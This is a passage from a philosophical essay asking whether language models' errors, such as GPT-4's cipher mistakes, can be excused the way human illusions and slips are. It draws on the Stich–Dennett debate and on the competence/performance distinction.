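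However, much of the uncertainty in vision also comes from the viewer. Only one velocity fitted every edge of Weiss and colleagues' rhombus, so the image determined the correct answer, as the cipher does. People still misjudged which way the rhombus was moving when it was faint and narrow. The Bayesian explanation is that their measurements were noisy.

A fixed answer can also be uncertain to someone who lacks the time to work it out. A person given one second to say whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 has to guess, even though the product is 408. Anderson included limits on computation in his method for this reason. McCoy and colleagues' derivation relies on such a limit, because it assumes that a neural network will rarely rule out a wrong sentence completely.

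If limited computation causes an error, extra computation should reduce it, as extra contrast reduces the illusion of slowness. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model was given a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", which makes no sense. After more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks". This is only one example, but it shows how a model can be uncertain even when it has enough evidence to decide. The improvement from older models to OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering, fits the same explanation.

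A theorist could use limited computation to excuse any error, because almost any error would disappear if the system had unlimited time and skill. Critics say Bayesian psychologists do something similar by adjusting their priors. To avoid this, we have to say in advance which limit is responsible and how the error should change when we relax it.

The Bayesian analysis also takes the model's poor grasp of a cipher as given. It explains why a system with that weakness would prefer common sentences, but not why GPT-4 couldn't follow a rule that the prompt stated in full. We need facts about GPT-4's training and design to explain that, just as we need facts about the eye to explain why its measurements are noisy.

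### Unusual conditions and ordinary use

Illusions seem to occur mainly in drawings, laboratories and the dark, while people encounter model errors in everyday work. If vision mostly works and language models mostly don't, the same type of explanation would excuse the errors of vision but not those of language models.

The cipher errors are poor evidence for this contrast because McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that put models in improbable situations, as vision scientists do with people when they draw a Müller-Lyer figure. Few users, for example, ask a chatbot to decode a message whose letters have been shifted by twelve places.

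The contrast also understates how often people see things wrongly. If a line's slant changes its apparent length by 10 percent or more, people must often misjudge lengths. They rarely notice, because they seldom need an exact length and can measure when they do. To compare people and models properly, we would need to know how often each makes errors that matter.

Still, the objection reveals a gap in adaptive explanations. Suppose a system gets 98 percent of common questions right and 20 percent of unusual ones. It will be right about 96 percent of the time if 2 percent of the questions it receives are unusual, but only 51 percent of the time if 60 percent are. The system and the cause of its errors are the same in both cases, but the process mostly works only in the first.

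People use their eyes mostly in conditions similar to those that shaped human vision. But users choose what to ask a language model, and they have good reason to ask about things they can't easily look up, which are often the things least written about. Whether a process mostly works is therefore a separate question for each use of a model. This difference doesn't make the two explanations different in kind, but it means that explaining the errors isn't enough to establish the fourth premise.

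### The boy with the wrong change

The comparison matters only if the third premise is true. On that premise, we are entitled to keep describing people as believers because their errors come from processes that mostly work. A dispute between Stich and Dennett is a good test of this.

We constantly explain people's mistakes by describing them as believers who have reasoned badly. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change. In another, an astronaut whose computer has failed calculates the settings for his controls by hand, makes a mistake and sends his craft into a spin. In another version, he may have forgotten to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he can see through the window. We rely on such explanations when deciding whom to blame.

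Stich also imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data logically implied that an explosion was coming. Nobody could have known this, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months after the accident. An ideal reasoner would have believed every consequence of the data, but Oscar didn't, and we don't blame him. Stich argues that if only ideally rational systems have beliefs, we can't describe the boy, the astronaut or Oscar at all. The scientific study of human reasoning would make no sense either, since psychologists describe their findings in terms of what people wrongly believe.

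Stich considers two replies. Dennett could keep the ideal and insist that people come close to it, or he could allow for imperfect believers and find out by experiment what each kind of creature gets wrong. Dennett had expressed doubts about allowing a fixed amount of error, comparing it to a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves per game. Stich prefers to allow for imperfection, but he would drop the ideal altogether. On his view, we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with ourselves, so we have no trouble with familiar mistakes like the boy's but struggle to describe the beliefs of someone whose mistakes we can't imagine making.

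Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He supposes that a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents and gives 11 cents change from a quarter. When the customer points this out, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush and hand over the other two cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed the change was right, and a blush because we think he wants to be honest and finds the sum easy. So even while describing his mistake, we assume that his beliefs and wants mostly fit together. Dennett doubts that there is always an exact answer to what the boy believed when he went wrong. To explain the error, we may have to look at how his mind works instead of at his reasons.

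Dennett also questions whether comparing others with ourselves is enough. He says that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on how much he knew about bridges. Pretending to have someone else's beliefs also requires knowledge.

The remark about bridges applies well to language models. Someone who imagines himself in GPT-4's place would never guess that it counts 30 letters more accurately than 29, but could predict this after reading McCoy and colleagues' results. If we compare models only with ourselves, as Stich proposes, their unfamiliar errors will always make it harder to describe them as having beliefs. But if knowledge can replace familiarity, as Dennett's reply suggests, these errors should become less of an obstacle as we learn more about them.

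### Does tolerance need an adaptive explanation?

Stich and Dennett disagree about much, but neither claims that the boy has beliefs because his mistake came from a useful process. We don't know why he got the sum wrong, and we don't need to know to decide whether he believes anything.

We attribute beliefs to people who experience illusions or make slips without first settling what causes these errors. People described each other as having beliefs long before Helmholtz proposed that perception is a best guess. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion, and no useful habit obviously explains why a student would put a five-dollar bill in his mouth.

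A defender of the third premise could say that this describes only what we do, while the premise is about what justifies it. People were right to boil water they thought might be unsafe before anyone knew about germs. Similarly, the usefulness of the processes that cause our errors might justify tolerating those errors, even if hardly anyone knows about the processes.

To test this, imagine two clerks. One is accurate except that an injury makes her read every 7 as a 1. Her errors are accidental, since the injury does nothing useful, yet we can easily describe her as believing that a bill for 700 dollars is for 100. The other clerk can't read the files, so he always gives the answer that was most common last year. That may be his best strategy, but he is wrong 40 percent of the time, and his answer never depends on the file. We would hesitate to say that he believes anything about the particular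 case.

An adaptive explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerating errors. We can describe the first clerk as a believer because her errors are limited and we can allow for them. Slips are harder to predict, but they are limited too, and people usually notice and correct them. Tolerating errors doesn't require a fixed quota like the one in Dennett's version of chess. Talk of beliefs becomes less useful as errors become more common or harder to predict, and how much error we can accept depends on what we want to predict.

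Adaptive explanations are still useful as evidence about where errors will occur. If we know that an error comes from a habit that works in familiar conditions, we can expect the error to be rare in those conditions, including ones we haven't tested. We can't expect this of an accidental fault, so we have to test to find out where it occurs.

The third premise is more plausible if we weaken it to say that people's errors are limited and predictable enough for talk of their beliefs to remain useful. The fourth premise must then make the same claim about models. A few accidental faults, such as glitch tokens, no longer matter much to the argument, but defending it now requires knowing how often models err in the tasks for which people want to describe them as having beliefs, which we cannot infer from even a convincing account of where the errors come from.

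### When a failure counts against an ability

We also excuse an error when we think someone has the ability but failed to show it. Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, introduced in linguistics in 1965, covers such cases. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises how the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it uses that knowledge on one occasion. A fair comparison has to allow for the constraints on each system's performance.

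Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of both definitions so as not to assume that a model has any. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it by panicking. They complain that AI researchers often discount a model's successes as performance without competence, but seldom consider that a model may fail despite being competent. Millière (2024) similarly argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that linguists may have been too quick to use the distinction to dismiss language models.

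One of the three reasons Millière and Rathkopf give for a competent model's failure is that the test may also require a skill other than the one being tested. Hu and Frank asked models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, and the models often did better by that measure. A model can evidently follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer a question about it.

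A model may also lack the computation it needs, like the one that first chose "jars", or one process may interfere with another. For example, small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, can develop a general method while answers they memorised earlier still interfere with it. They do better on new sums once training has removed the memorised answers.

Unequal tests can make models look less competent than people. One study found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but it gave instructions, practice and feedback only to the people. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did at least as well as people, even on harder sentences.

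Millière and Rathkopf decide whether a failure counts against an ability by asking whether the failure's cause lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If the cause lies elsewhere, the failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing. They add that a model can have an ability even if it uses an unfamiliar method. A network that follows a general procedure for adding numbers can add, even if people do it differently, but one that has only memorised a table of sums cannot.

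This excuse conflicts with the one in the argument from human precedent. An adaptive by-product comes from the process that usually succeeds, but under Millière and Rathkopf's test, a failure is excusable when it comes from some other process. A single error therefore can't be excused in both ways with respect to the same ability.

GPT-4's preference for common words led it to write "own" for "owl". If the ability in question is reading ordinary messages in a cipher, this preference is part of what makes GPT-4 good at it, and the error is a by-product. If the ability is applying the rule to each letter, the preference interferes, and GPT-4 might be able to apply the rule better than its answers suggest. But then the preference must also have helped GPT-4 decode some messages correctly, so anyone who discounts its failures on improbable sentences for this reason should also discount some of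 its successes on probable ones.

### Excuses that can be tested

If every failure can be excused, saying that a system has an ability predicts nothing. *Just aware enough* cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" in appropriate conditions. They also require that the success not be a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers. The definition is sensible, but someone could protect any claim of ability from refutation by saying after each failure that the conditions weren't appropriate or that the model wasn't trying.

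A good excuse for a failure can be hard to tell from a bad one, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program.

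Both explanations fit the lower scores, but they predict different results on further tests. We could ask the models to find the letter two places after another in the new alphabet, with no analogy involved. If they can do this and still fail the puzzles, counting isn't the problem. If they can't, but solve the puzzles when a program counts for them, the counting explanation is a good one, provided that the program doesn't also solve the analogy.

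Redefining a term can also make an excuse untestable. Stich warns that if Dennett used "rational" to mean whatever natural selection favours, evolved creatures would be rational by definition except when they malfunctioned. Logic and decision theory would then not help predict their behaviour, because natural selection sometimes favours bad logic. Defenders of language models would make the same mistake if they counted any answer that training had favoured as a success.

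CounterCount partly tests the excuse that models can count legs but their expectations interfere. If that is true, weakening the expectation or strengthening the evidence should help. Alzahrani and colleagues tried both, and both helped, but most of the errors remained. Either these were weak ways of removing the interference, or many of the errors occur because the models don't count very well.
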